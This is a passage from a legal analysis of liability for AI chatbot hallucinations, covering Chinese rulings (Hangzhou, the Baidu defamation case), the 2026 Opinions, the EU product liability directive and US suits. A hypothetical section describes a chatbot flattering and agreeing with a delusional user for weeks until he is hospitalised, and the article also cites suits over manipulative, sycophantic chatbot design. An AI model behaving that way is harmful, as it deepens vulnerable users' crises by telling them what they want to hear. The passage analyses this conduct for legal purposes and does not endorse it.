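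He would therefore have lost even if the company had posted no warnings and used no retrieval. Lawyers interviewed by Xinhua considered the case unusual because there was no obvious loss and the app was general-purpose, not a robot or a specialised professional tool. CTILS considers it an open question what a provider must do when a hallucination causes death or psychological harm, especially to children or other vulnerable users.

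### A wrong drug dose

A father asks the same chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler who weighs 12 kilograms. A normal dose is about 180 milligrams. The chatbot answers 1,800 milligrams, the father gives that dose, and the child suffers liver damage.

The family would not face most of the obstacles that defeated Liang. The child has a physical injury, which hospital records can prove and which is itself evidence of a wrongful act. Causation is also easier to show because the father acted on the reply. But on Sun's reading of the 2026 Opinions, the family would still have to prove fault.

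The general notice on the chat screen would not be enough, because the question concerned a child's safety and the Hangzhou court expects an explicit warning at that point. It is less clear whether the provider would also have to meet a higher standard of accuracy. The court said services extending into healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet stricter technical requirements and take special steps to protect users. A general chatbot is not a medical service, but its provider knows that people ask it about medicines. The provider could detect questions about doses and answer them only from a verified drug database, or decline to give a number. Several factors in Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions, such as the setting and the potential risk, support expecting the provider to do so.

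In *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值* (2026), Yu Guoming, Jin Liping and Su Fang make the related argument that people should tolerate more hallucination in some settings than in others. They suggest balancing accuracy against creativity by adjusting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. A low temperature makes sense for medical questions and is easy to set. But it makes answers more consistent, not necessarily more correct, so it would be poor evidence of care by itself.

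Guo Bing, who runs a data law institute at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, told 环球网 that providers may need stricter accuracy measures in medicine and law, but that users should do most of the checking because companies can hardly review all their output. This is reasonable for a question about a college campus, which anyone can look up on the college's website. But a patient who asks whether two prescriptions are safe together usually cannot judge the answer, so it is unreasonable to leave the checking to them.

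### A warning the user never saw

The Hangzhou court considered where the company displayed its warnings, not whether Liang had read them. That is sensible, because a provider can display a warning prominently but cannot make users read it, and a user who ignores a prominent warning has little reason to complain.

On-screen notices would not be enough if the father had asked a smart speaker and heard the dose read aloud, because he would never have seen a welcome page or a chat screen. The duty is meant to let users understand the system's limits, and a notice he had no chance to see cannot do that. A provider that offers answers by voice should give its warnings by voice too. Similarly, a company that builds an app on someone else's model needs its own notices, because its customers may never see the ones in the developer's app.

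Developers would have to use ordinary accuracy measures even if their warnings were perfect. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Xinhua that making developers answer for the accuracy of everything their models generate would be unrealistic, but that they cannot use this as an excuse for neglecting their duties. Courts have a practical reason to be strict about accuracy measures. Warnings are easy to add, so every provider will display them, and users tend to stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer.

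### When the whole industry lags

A weakness of a standard based on industry practice is that if every provider leaves out an affordable safeguard, each can point to the others and call the omission normal.

A federal appeals court in New York dealt with this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugboats whose barges sank in a storm. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most of the industry had not adopted them. The court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts can treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they decide what care requires.

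Chinese judges can now reach the same result. Article 3 refers to the measures a company took and to what was technically possible, but doesn't mention industry custom, so a judge could find a provider careless for omitting a proven, affordable safeguard that none of its competitors used. Xiao's wording makes that finding harder to reach, because it requires a measure to be common as well as effective.

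How a provider's accuracy compares with the industry's also depends on which industry is used for comparison. A University of Hong Kong team led by Jiang Zhenhui tested 37 Chinese and American models on prompts in Chinese and published the results in *大语言模型幻觉控制能力深度测评报告* (2025). Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 came first and second at avoiding hallucinations. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro led the Chinese models but was well behind the best international ones. A provider could therefore be average in China and poor by world standards. Requiring it to match a foreign competitor's model would be unfair if it could not obtain or reproduce that model, but the gap is a good reason to ask which methods the better developers used and whether those methods were available to the provider.

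The average may not be good either. Xinhua cites a Tsinghua University report from February 2025 in which several popular models had hallucination rates above 19% on tests of factual accuracy. If judges applied "average market level" literally, many ordinary providers would be below it at any given time. The phrase more sensibly refers to the precautions that competent providers normally take.

Written standards could make the comparison easier. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out China's basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The translators say the final text has much more detail on good practice than an earlier draft, but they doubt its stricter measures can be enforced because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast. A judge could still use such a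 document as evidence of what a careful provider does, even if many providers ignore it.

The usual measures will also change as models improve. Using retrieval helped to show care in June 2025, but once almost every chatbot has it, a claimant may ask whether the provider also checked each answer against the sources it retrieved. A fair court would judge the provider by the usual practice when it gave the answer, not at the time of trial. The defendant in Liang's case has since adjusted its algorithm to reduce hallucinations, according to 环球网. That does not prove it was careless earlier, but it may be some evidence of what was technically possible. US federal courts generally do not admit later repairs as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

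### Wrong information in North America and Europe

The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) contrasts with Liang's. A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The answer indicated that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which was contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, even though another page of the website had the correct rule. It awarded the man about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

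Both decisions treat a chatbot as having no legal personality. This helped the Hangzhou company, because the model could not make a promise on its behalf, but left Air Canada with nobody else to blame. The outcomes are easy to reconcile because Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's own fares, which the Hangzhou judges had treated as a different situation. The customer had also paid too much as a result of the answer.

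US law is more favourable to those who merely publish information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. A chatbot company could cite this ruling in the paracetamol case, but the comparison is imperfect because a publisher distributes an author's work, while a chatbot company's own system composes the answer. The better-known American suits over harm to chatbot users raise other questions. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin Yanyan and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Garcia* and *Raine v. OpenAI* as cases about manipulative design, weak protection for minors and failures to detect danger.

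In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who suffered a skin reaction after an Austrian newspaper advised applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, so she had to rely on national law. As in Hangzhou, wrong information alone did not lead to strict liability.

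In June 2025, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings. The authority was enforcing consumer-protection law and did not award compensation, but it expected much the same precaution as the Hangzhou court.

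## Product liability as the alternative to fault

The Hangzhou court treated the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to show that the company was careless. If the court had treated it as a product, he would have had to show that it was defective. Under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, a producer is liable for damage that a defect in its product causes, however careful the producer was.

### What a claimant has to prove

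Lawyers usually distinguish between manufacturing, design and warning defects. A robot lawnmower has a manufacturing defect if, unlike the rest of its batch, it leaves the factory with a cracked blade. It has a design defect if no mower of that model stops when it meets a child's foot. It has a warning defect if the sensor fails in heavy rain and the manual doesn't mention this. Everyone who uses a given chatbot gets more or less the same model, so disputes about generative AI will nearly always concern design or warnings.

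China's Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property. A product that fails a national or industry safety standard also counts as defective.

Suppose the mower's maker tested it for two years, bought the best sensors and still missed the problem with children's feet. The maker would have a good defence under fault liability but would probably have to pay under product liability, because the court would examine the mower rather than the maker's efforts. The injured child's family could also buy the same model and test it, without seeing the maker's internal records.

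Strict liability for design defects is less strict than it sounds. A court has to decide whether the danger was unreasonable, and in many US states the claimant must identify a safer design that the maker could have used at reasonable cost. That is close to asking what a careful maker would have done. Chinese producers also have a defence if the science available when they put the product into circulation could not have revealed the defect.

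The claimant must still prove causation and a type of loss that product liability covers, mainly injury or damage to property. According to *Product Liability and Safety* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026), a guide for practitioners, a judicial interpretation of September 2024 clarified that a buyer can claim for the defective product itself as well as for other property. A missed college application is neither an injury nor damage to property, so Liang would probably have lost under product liability too.

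### Testing the Hangzhou court's reasons

In 浙江法治报, Cheng Xiao commented on the judgment and said that scholars disagree strongly about which kind of liability should apply to generative AI. Dai and colleagues write that China is still exploring the use of product liability in disputes over emerging technologies. The Hangzhou court's four reasons for choosing fault liability are therefore open to challenge.

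The court said that a general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard. But the Product Quality Law doesn't require a product to have a single purpose, and a court can find a danger unreasonable where no official standard exists. A tester could run a chatbot through 1,000 simulated conversations with distressed users and count how often it makes things worse. Deciding how many bad replies are too many is harder, since no chatbot handles every conversation well. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on reforming product liability, proposes technical standards that reflect AI's particular safety needs. It proposes judging unreasonable danger by the product's instructions, its updates and its ability to learn, among other things. It also argues that AI output can be a product, because a product need not be tangible.

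The court also said that information does not normally create high danger in the Civil Code's sense. That is true, but product liability does not require high danger. The Code covers highly dangerous activities, such as running a nuclear plant, in a separate chapter. A toaster is not highly dangerous, but its maker is still liable if a defect makes it catch fire.

A better version of the argument is that information usually hurts people only when they act on it, so they have a chance to check it first. Even so, US courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools. In *Winter*, the court contrasted a mushroom guide with such charts. A chatbot resembles a book when it discusses philosophy but is more like a chart when it gives a drug dose.

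The argument that providers cannot foresee or control output is the weakest of the four. A drinks company also cannot predict which of its bottles will explode. Strict liability developed partly for such cases, because the company can reduce the number of explosions and insure against the rest. A chatbot provider cannot predict a particular reply, but it can measure how often a type of bad reply occurs. It also has more control after release than a toaster maker, because it can change the model for all its users overnight. The argument is stronger for the developer of an open model.

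The Hangzhou judge Xiao Wan warned in 浙江法治报 of a "chilling effect" on the industry if courts imposed strict liability at an early stage. Xiao added that judging fault case by case lets courts develop standards as the technology changes. This is plausible, but Xiao offered no figures. Liability for defects would not make companies pay for every wrong answer, and the limits on recoverable loss would exclude most claims like Liang's. The worry is more serious for rare but severe injuries, because insurers have little data to set premiums and one large claim could bankrupt a small company.

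The Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee was less protective of the industry than the Hangzhou court. According to People's Court Daily, the committee wanted judges to restrain AI companies' drive for profit and push them to take more responsibility for safety. But it approved guidance that keeps chatbots under fault liability.

### AI products in the 2026 Opinions

The Opinions accept product liability for some kinds of AI. In Sun's account, these are AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, which act directly on people and property. Generative AI mainly produces digital information, so fault remains the rule. To decide whether an AI product is defective, courts weigh factors including:

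- the nature and use of the product
- its ability to learn by itself
- how much control the user has over the system

The robot mower's intended use matters because a mower for family gardens has to be safer around children than one for fenced fields. How much the user controls it also matters, because a mower that works unattended has to detect and correct its own errors.

Self-learning is harder to assess. If a mower learns a dangerous route six months after the sale, the producer may raise the normal defence that the defect did not exist when the mower left the factory. But the producer chose to sell a machine that keeps learning. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* argues that this defence must take account of learning and updates. It also suggests limiting the defence that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, for example by requiring producers to keep monitoring their products. Both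 proposals make sense for products that stay connected to the producer.

The focus on physical form could produce odd results. Suppose the same language model runs in a phone app and in a talking toy bear, and each tells a child that a cleaning fluid is safe to drink. The bear is a physical product, so its owner's family could argue that they need not prove carelessness, while the app user's family would have to. A court could avoid the difference by treating the bear's words as a separate information service, but then product law would not cover the bear's most dangerous feature.

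Article 3 makes fault only the default, so a claimant could still argue that a particular AI app is a product under the Product Quality Law and that strict liability already applies to it. After the Opinions, this argument would be difficult to make for a general chatbot, but it is more plausible for software that controls a medical device.

The drafters' reasoning also fits some harms better than others. People's Court Daily reports that they adapted the notice rule to generative AI because they thought it closely resembled ordinary online infringement. The comparison works when a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, because that person can complain, but it works badly when a chatbot injures its own user in a private conversation, since there may be nobody to send a notice before the damage occurs.

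### Cars that share the driving

The Opinions are more specific about cars. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports that when a vehicle defect and a driver's error combine to cause an accident, the victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Shen Weixing told 央视新闻 that each pays according to its share of responsibility under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, or equally if a court cannot determine the shares. For a 300,000 yuan loss, a driver who is 60% responsible would pay 180,000 yuan and the manufacturer 120,000, while an equal split would be 150,000 each.

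Newsgd also reports that manufacturers and dealers can be liable if their misleading claims about a car's level of automation harm consumers. Fang welcomes this as a limit on terms such as "self-driving".

Clear disclosure can also help a manufacturer avoid liability. Dai and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Taizhou about an emergency braking system that could not detect certain objects in some situations. The manual clearly explained this, and the court held that the system was not defective. The result is reasonable if no better system was available at a reasonable price. If one was, a warning in the manual should not have been enough, particularly for pedestrians, who never see the manual.

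### The revised EU directive

The European Union, by contrast, treats software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law, covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The preamble classes developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company in a case like Liang's therefore could not avoid the directive by calling its chatbot a service.

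A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people can be expected to use it, what its intended users need and whether it can keep learning after release. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, describes continuous learning as a new criterion that the directive covers in limited detail. Chinese and European judges will therefore face much the same problem of judging self-learning products without detailed rules.

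The preamble also says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This is stricter than the Taizhou ruling, though a warning can still affect the level of safety that people are entitled to expect.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the claimant used the property only for professional purposes, and loss of data, unless the claimant used the data for professional purposes at all. It does not cover pure economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. Liang's claim, and claims over copied characters or damaged reputations, would therefore remain outside it.

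The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Courts can presume a defect or causation in some situations, such as when a product breaks mandatory safety rules or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can rebut the presumption.

A chatbot company's best argument may be that the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. This exclusion covers the contents of an e-book and fits the *Krone-Verlag* ruling on horseradish. The company would say that a harmful reply is information, while the claimant would say that the software malfunctioned. The claimant has the better argument because the software's purpose is to produce replies.

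Products already on the market by 9 December 2026 remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial software update can count as a new product. Member states have until the same date to write the new directive into national law, and Germany's justice ministry published a draft of a new Product Liability Act in September 2025. Member states generally cannot offer claimants more or less protection than the new directive does. But they may remove the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, so the outcome of a case could depend on the country.

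The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### *Garcia* and later American cases

US product liability law traditionally applied to tangible goods. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether it extends to a chatbot app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the plaintiff's claims concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks. She did not extend this to the ideas and expression within the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

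The distinction makes sense for age checks, since a company can add them without changing what the chatbot writes. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters its users, because the flattery is both a design choice and the content of the conversation. Because the case settled in January 2026, no appeal court will resolve the question in that case, and other judges don't have to follow the trial judge's ruling.

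The California verdict against Meta in March 2026, which Zhao cites, shows that claimants may not need product liability to challenge a design. In 2023 the judge overseeing the group of cases that included this one rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims to continue. The claimant therefore had to prove fault, which was harder than proving a defect would have been, but did not have to argue that a social media app is a product.

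Lawyers often plead both product liability and negligence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged defective design and missing warnings alongside negligence. Pleading both is a sensible precaution while courts disagree about what counts as a product.

### A chatbot that worsens a mental crisis

Suppose a 24-year-old man, Chen, tells a general-purpose chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him. For three weeks it agrees with him, praises his insight and helps him list the evidence. He stops sleeping, ignores his sister's calls and spends two months in hospital with psychosis. The chat screen displays the usual notice that answers may be wrong. The company has safeguards for users who mention suicide, but none for users with delusions.

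In China, Chen would have to prove fault, and the case could go either way. He would be in a better position than Liang because the Civil Code protects mental health as part of the right to health, so his loss would not be purely economic. The company would say that no competitor could reliably detect delusions and that it had displayed a warning. Chen could answer that a general warning is little use to someone who is losing touch with reality, and that the company already ran a similar check for suicide. He could also argue that a provider should meet the stricter standard for emotional companionship services if it knows that many users confide in it.

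If the company released the chatbot in 2027, Chen could claim for psychosis in the EU without proving carelessness. He would argue that people are entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage delusions, since companies can foresee that some users will be ill. What competitors did would matter less than in China, because the defence based on scientific knowledge depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether the rest of the industry had dealt with it. The company could still argue that the replies were only information. It could also argue that Chen would have become ill anyway, so he would need medical evidence and the dated chat records.

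In the United States, much would depend on the state. If the court followed *Garcia*, Chen would have a stronger claim against the app's features, such as its tendency to agree with users and its failure to suggest outside help, than against any particular sentence about the neighbours. In California, once he showed that the design had caused his injury, the company might have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In a state that requires proof of a safer design, he would need an expert to show that the chatbot could have challenged his beliefs without becoming much less useful to everyone else. If the company had tested and rejected such a version, the test results would be strong evidence. They would also help him in Hangzhou by showing what was technically possible.

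## False statements about real people and the duty to act after notice

A wrong answer can also harm someone who never used the chatbot. If a chatbot falsely tells a stranger that a named lawyer has been to prison, the lawyer has seen no warning, accepted no user agreement and may never learn of the conversation. Unlike Liang, he need not persuade a court that the law protects the interest he lost, because reputation is one of the personality rights protected by the Civil Code.

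In the leading Chinese case, a Nanjing appeal court held an AI provider liable for a defamatory hallucination. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) calls the ruling one of the clearest signals yet that Chinese courts will hold AI providers accountable for harmful output, although it stops short of strict liability.

### The lawyer with an invented conviction

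Li Xiaoliang, a Nanjing lawyer, often looked himself up on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. In September 2024 he noticed search suggestions about whether he had gone to prison, for how long and when he got out. *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (Red Star News, 2026), which draws on the judgment, reports that one of Baidu's AI answers correctly stated that he was still practising and that nothing indicated he had been in prison. But on 30 September, a search for the length of his sentence returned an AI answer that he had been sentenced to three years for causing an explosion, next to a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes.

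The answer linked to what appeared to be a criminal judgment against a Li Xiaoliang in an explosion case. Baidu later said that its model had matched the lawyer's photograph to a source about someone with the same name. People's Court Daily's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026) instead says the AI made up the criminal sentence, which was not based on any real judgment. On either account, the lawyer had no such conviction.

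The two newspapers also describe Li's complaint differently. According to People's Court Daily, Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and an email after seeing the answer, and Baidu took no action. Red Star News dates the letter to 27 September, three days before the answer about the explosion. It also reports that Li complained through several other channels and received replies by phone and email, but thought the false material kept coming back. Red Star's dates are probably more reliable because they come from the judgment. They also make Baidu's position worse, because they mean that, before the answer appeared, Baidu already knew its search pages were linking Li to crime.

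Li sued in the Nanjing Jiangbei New Area People's Court. He asked for deletion, an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, and more than 450,000 yuan.

### Why Baidu was liable

Baidu argued that it could not have foreseen the harm, that the technology was at an early stage and that its model had limited ability to tell people with the same name apart. It also blamed the search terms, which were about the length of the sentence. Li replied that he had clicked on Baidu's suggestions and would not have searched for his own conviction unprompted.

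The court found that the text and photograph together clearly pointed to Li and would lower his standing. Baidu was at fault because it had used AI to combine them and had displayed the result in a public online space. The court did not hold Baidu liable for the search suggestions. By May 2026 the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court had dismissed Baidu's appeal.

The courts reasoned mainly that Baidu's AI answer produced and published content, whereas a traditional search engine gathers information, so Baidu had a higher duty to review that content and prevent harm. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, told Legal Daily (*舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”*, 2026) that producing and publishing the content also ruled out the protection available to platforms that carry other people's content. In Xu's view, the test was whether Baidu had taken the precautions it should have, not whether it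 could foresee this particular result.

The published reasoning explains more clearly why Baidu was responsible for the answer than what Baidu should have done. Xu suggests filtering, fact-checking and rapid correction for high-risk subjects such as criminal records. A much smaller precaution might have been enough. Baidu could have withheld the photograph unless the source matched Li's profession and city as well as his name, which would have taken little effort even in 2024.

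The result is consistent with the Hangzhou ruling. *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (Workers' Daily, 2026) attributes the different outcomes to how much control each provider had and how far it had processed the information. The kind of harm also matters, because the false information about a campus misled only the user who asked for it, and he could check it. Retrieval had helped the Hangzhou company show that it was careful, but in Nanjing, if Baidu's explanation is right, retrieval supplied the document about the wrong man.

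Li received only a written apology. Baidu had already deleted the answer, and he had no evidence of his losses. The court preferred a written apology partly to limit further harm from online publicity. Baidu missed the ten-day deadline, so Li applied for compulsory enforcement. He had received the apology by 22 September 2026. Baidu had also applied for a retrial, and it was not yet known whether a court would grant one.

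### What Article 7 requires

The Supreme People's Court issued its own rule, Article 7 of the 2026 Opinions, four months after news of the appeal ruling. It covers generated content that infringes personality rights such as reputation and privacy. The complainant must provide preliminary evidence and their real identity, as under the ordinary notice rule. The provider must then promptly stop generating the content or take similar measures, and it is liable for the damage if it does not.

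Suppose a teacher discovers that a chatbot calls her a convicted thief. A dated screenshot of the question and answer, with a copy of her identity card, would show who she is and what the chatbot generated. She could add a police certificate showing that she has no criminal record, although Article 7 requires only preliminary evidence.

The article sets no deadline. Under the Supreme People's Court's older rules on personality rights online, judges decide whether a provider acted promptly by considering the type of service, the precision of the notice and the seriousness of the infringement. A provider should be able to block an accusation of theft within days, even if a permanent correction takes months.

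This procedure is vulnerable to false complaints. On an ordinary website, the person who wrote a post can respond that it is true. A chatbot's statement has no such author to defend it, so a fraudster with a real conviction could send complaints until the chatbot stopped mentioning the conviction. The provider risks liability if it ignores a valid complaint and loses little by accepting a false one. Article 1195 makes people liable for harm that their wrongful notices cause to users or providers, but it gives no remedy to members of the public who wanted the information.

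Article 7 has a separate rule for users who maliciously induce a model to produce infringing content, for example by instructing it to write a news report about a rival's imaginary arrest. The user is liable. After notice, the provider must stop generating the content and block the relevant prompts. If it fails to, the victim can claim against both the user and the provider under Article 1195, but the provider shares liability only for the additional harm. The sentence on hallucinations contains no such limit, so a victim could argue that a provider that ignores a complaint must also pay for harm done before the complaint.

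Many users who spread falsehoods are careless rather than malicious. In the Beijing case about the dead livestreaming host, the user provided a screen recording of how he had made the script. According to the Beijing Internet Court's account, *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026), he asked for a script that encouraged people to look after their health, then asked the AI to add online reports. Neither prompt was malicious. He was liable because he published the result without checking it, and that kind of liability does not depend on Article 7.

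### Advance review and whose statement it is

According to 央视新闻, Zhou Jiahai of the Supreme People's Court defended waiting for a complaint partly on the grounds that providers generate too much output to review in advance. This argument is persuasive for output as a whole but less so for criminal accusations against named people, because software can detect most answers that contain both a name and a crime and run an extra check on only those.

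Six months earlier, Cheng Xiao (2026) had argued in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* that the notice rule should not protect AI companies from liability for what their models write. The rule exists for services that store or transmit other people's content. An AI company selects and labels the training data, designs the algorithms and trains the model, and the law already requires it to prevent false and harmful output. Cheng concludes that the output is the company's own act and that ordinary fault liability should apply. He accepts that a user's conduct or the limits of current technology may reduce the company's share of the liability. Some scholars he discusses object that an AI company has less control over its output than a conventional publisher.

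The Supreme People's Court preferred the analogy with online platforms. The difference matters most for the first false answer, before anyone can complain. Cheng would ask whether the provider had broken a specific legal duty or, if not, whether it had been careless given the technology of the time. He would borrow the factors the Civil Code uses to judge whether a news organisation checked its facts, including the credibility of the source, the likely damage to reputation and the cost of checking. Under Cheng's approach, a search engine could be liable the first time it falsely stated that someone had been convicted.

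Article 7 doesn't clearly rule out liability without a notice. It makes a provider liable for ignoring a notice but doesn't expressly limit liability to that situation, and Article 3 preserves ordinary fault liability. But Article 7 also directs judges to be cautious about holding providers liable, so a claimant who gave no notice will need good evidence that the provider failed to take a precaution.

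### Red flags in generated text

The adjudication committee left open the use of the red-flag rule for obvious infringements, which is another way a duty to act could arise without a complaint. People's Court Daily quotes the committee's view that companies cannot take the profits without the responsibility.

Article 1197 applies when a provider knows or should know that a *user* is infringing someone's rights through its service, as when a person has a chatbot write fifty versions of a false rape allegation and the provider's monitoring system flags every one. It does not naturally cover a hallucination, since the user may have asked an innocent question. In that case, a judge would have to extend the rule by analogy or treat the provider's knowledge as evidence of fault under Article 1165(1).

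Either method makes sense when the provider knows about the particular falsehood. Its staff may have discussed a widely shared screenshot or found the error in their own tests. Knowing only that models sometimes invent things is different, because if that were enough, a provider would be strictly liable for every defamatory answer.

### How to stop a model repeating a falsehood

The AI provider has no post to delete, so the necessary measures depend on how its model came to produce the accusation against the teacher. The model may have learned it in training, taken it from a retrieved page, or made it up from only her name and a leading question.

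The quickest fix is a filter that stops any answer containing the person's name. The provider can add one within hours without changing the model. A filter can miss a misspelling or a description such as "the head of maths at that school", and it also blocks true information. After the judgment, Baidu's chatbot stopped answering questions about Li Xiaoliang. When Red Star's reporter tested it on 22 September, it gave no information about him but answered questions about other lawyers. Li is considering another lawsuit over this. His objection is reasonable, since a lawyer needs potential clients to be able to find him.

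A narrower filter could block only answers that link the teacher to theft. It would still allow accurate answers about her work, but a crude version would also block the statement that a chatbot had falsely accused her of theft.

If the accusation came from a retrieved page, the provider can remove that page from its search index or correct how its system matches pages to people. If the page is accurate and the model misread it, these fixes do not help, and the provider has to improve how the model uses sources, for instance by checking each accusation against the passage meant to support it before the answer appears.

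Retraining, which the Interim Measures list as one way to correct a model, is slower. A developer can train the model on examples with the right answer, but the false claim about the teacher's conviction is not stored in a single entry that the developer could correct. After retraining, the model may answer the questions in the examples correctly but still get others wrong, or it may refuse harmless questions about teachers. Retraining is more useful for a recurring type of error, such as accepting that a person is guilty because the question assumes it.

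The provider also has to test whether the measure worked. If it asks 300 representative questions and gets no false accusation, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If 10,000 people ask about the teacher the next month, a 1% rate would still mean about 100 false answers. A court should not conclude from one screenshot of an answer without the accusation that the provider has stopped generating it, or from one later failure that the provider did nothing.

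### Two people with one name

Filters are especially crude when people share a name. Suppose two men called Wang Lei live in Nanjing, one a dentist and the other a convicted fraudster. Without a filter, a model could attribute the fraud to the dentist. Blocking the name protects him, but it also hides a true conviction from people who may want to do business with the fraudster.

A better safeguard is to require a second matching detail, such as an employer or date of birth, before linking a criminal record to a person. Without one, the answer can state that a court convicted someone of this name and that his identity is uncertain. It should not include the dentist's photograph. This is still imperfect because some readers will assume that the convicted man is the only Wang Lei they know.

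A similar confusion led to one of the early American lawsuits. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace expert, sued Microsoft in 2023 after its Bing search engine treated him and Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty in a terrorism case, as the same person. A federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024, so the court never decided whether Microsoft should have told the two men apart.

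### When notice comes too late

The obvious objection to Article 7 is that the victim may already have lost a job or a client by the time anyone gives notice. Often nobody gives notice, because nobody outside a private conversation sees the answer. People can check what a newspaper has printed about them, but the teacher would have to guess which questions other people ask about her to find the false answers.

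Acting quickly still limits the damage, but it doesn't correct what earlier readers believe. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, proposes that providers send a correction to the users who received the falsehood, or publish corrections on a dedicated page. Sending it directly is better, because people who saw the accusation are unlikely to visit a corrections page. But the provider can do this only if it keeps records of who received which answer, and the correction could introduce the accusation to someone who had skimmed past it. Xu Wei also thinks apologies are unsuitable for generative AI. In Li's case, the court ordered only an apology, which did nothing to reach anyone who had seen the false answer.

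A duty that begins with a complaint is not enough by itself for serious accusations. The Nanjing court's higher duty of review partly addresses this problem, at least for answers displayed on a public search page.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

US defamation law has no notice rule. A claimant must generally prove fault, harm and a false statement of fact that reached a third person. To prove fault, a private person must show at least negligence, while a public figure must show actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

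Terms.Law's *Hallucinations vs Defamation* (2025) describes *Walters v. OpenAI* as the first US lawsuit over a ChatGPT hallucination. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. It generated a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for several reasons:

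- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had indicated that it could not open the link he supplied, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl soon established that the accusation was false.
- Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors, and releasing a model that sometimes makes them was not negligent in itself.
- Walters was a public figure, and he had no evidence of actual malice.
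- He had suffered no loss, since Riehl did not publish the accusation. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law required before he could seek punitive damages.

The court's reasoning on negligence is close to the Hangzhou court's, but its reasoning on warnings is harder to apply elsewhere because Riehl was a journalist who had the real complaint and doubted what he read. A homeowner who sees a two-sentence search summary about a builder may simply hire someone else. The ruling comes from a trial court, so courts in other states can disagree.

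OpenAI did not rely on Section 230's protection. Some of the American scholars Cheng discusses think a model is more likely to qualify for it when extracting text from a website than when composing new text. On that view, the protection would be weakest for an invented criminal accusation, because no website supplied it.

### The Starbuck and Wolf River suits

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025. He alleged that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and kept making false statements about him after he complained in August 2024. A senior Meta executive apologised publicly and admitted that the company's first fix had not addressed the underlying problem. Meta settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on the claim.

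Starbuck's complaint is important because he is a public figure. Nobody at Meta may have known about the first false answer, but once he had sent evidence, he could argue that the company knew the accusation was false and allowed it to continue. Meta could have answered that a failed attempt to fix a model is not reckless.

In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. Google responded that hallucinations are a known problem and that creative prompting can make a chatbot produce misleading statements. In November it asked the court to dismiss the case. The prompting argument matters to whether anyone besides Starbuck saw and believed the output, but it is weaker if ordinary questions produced the same accusations.

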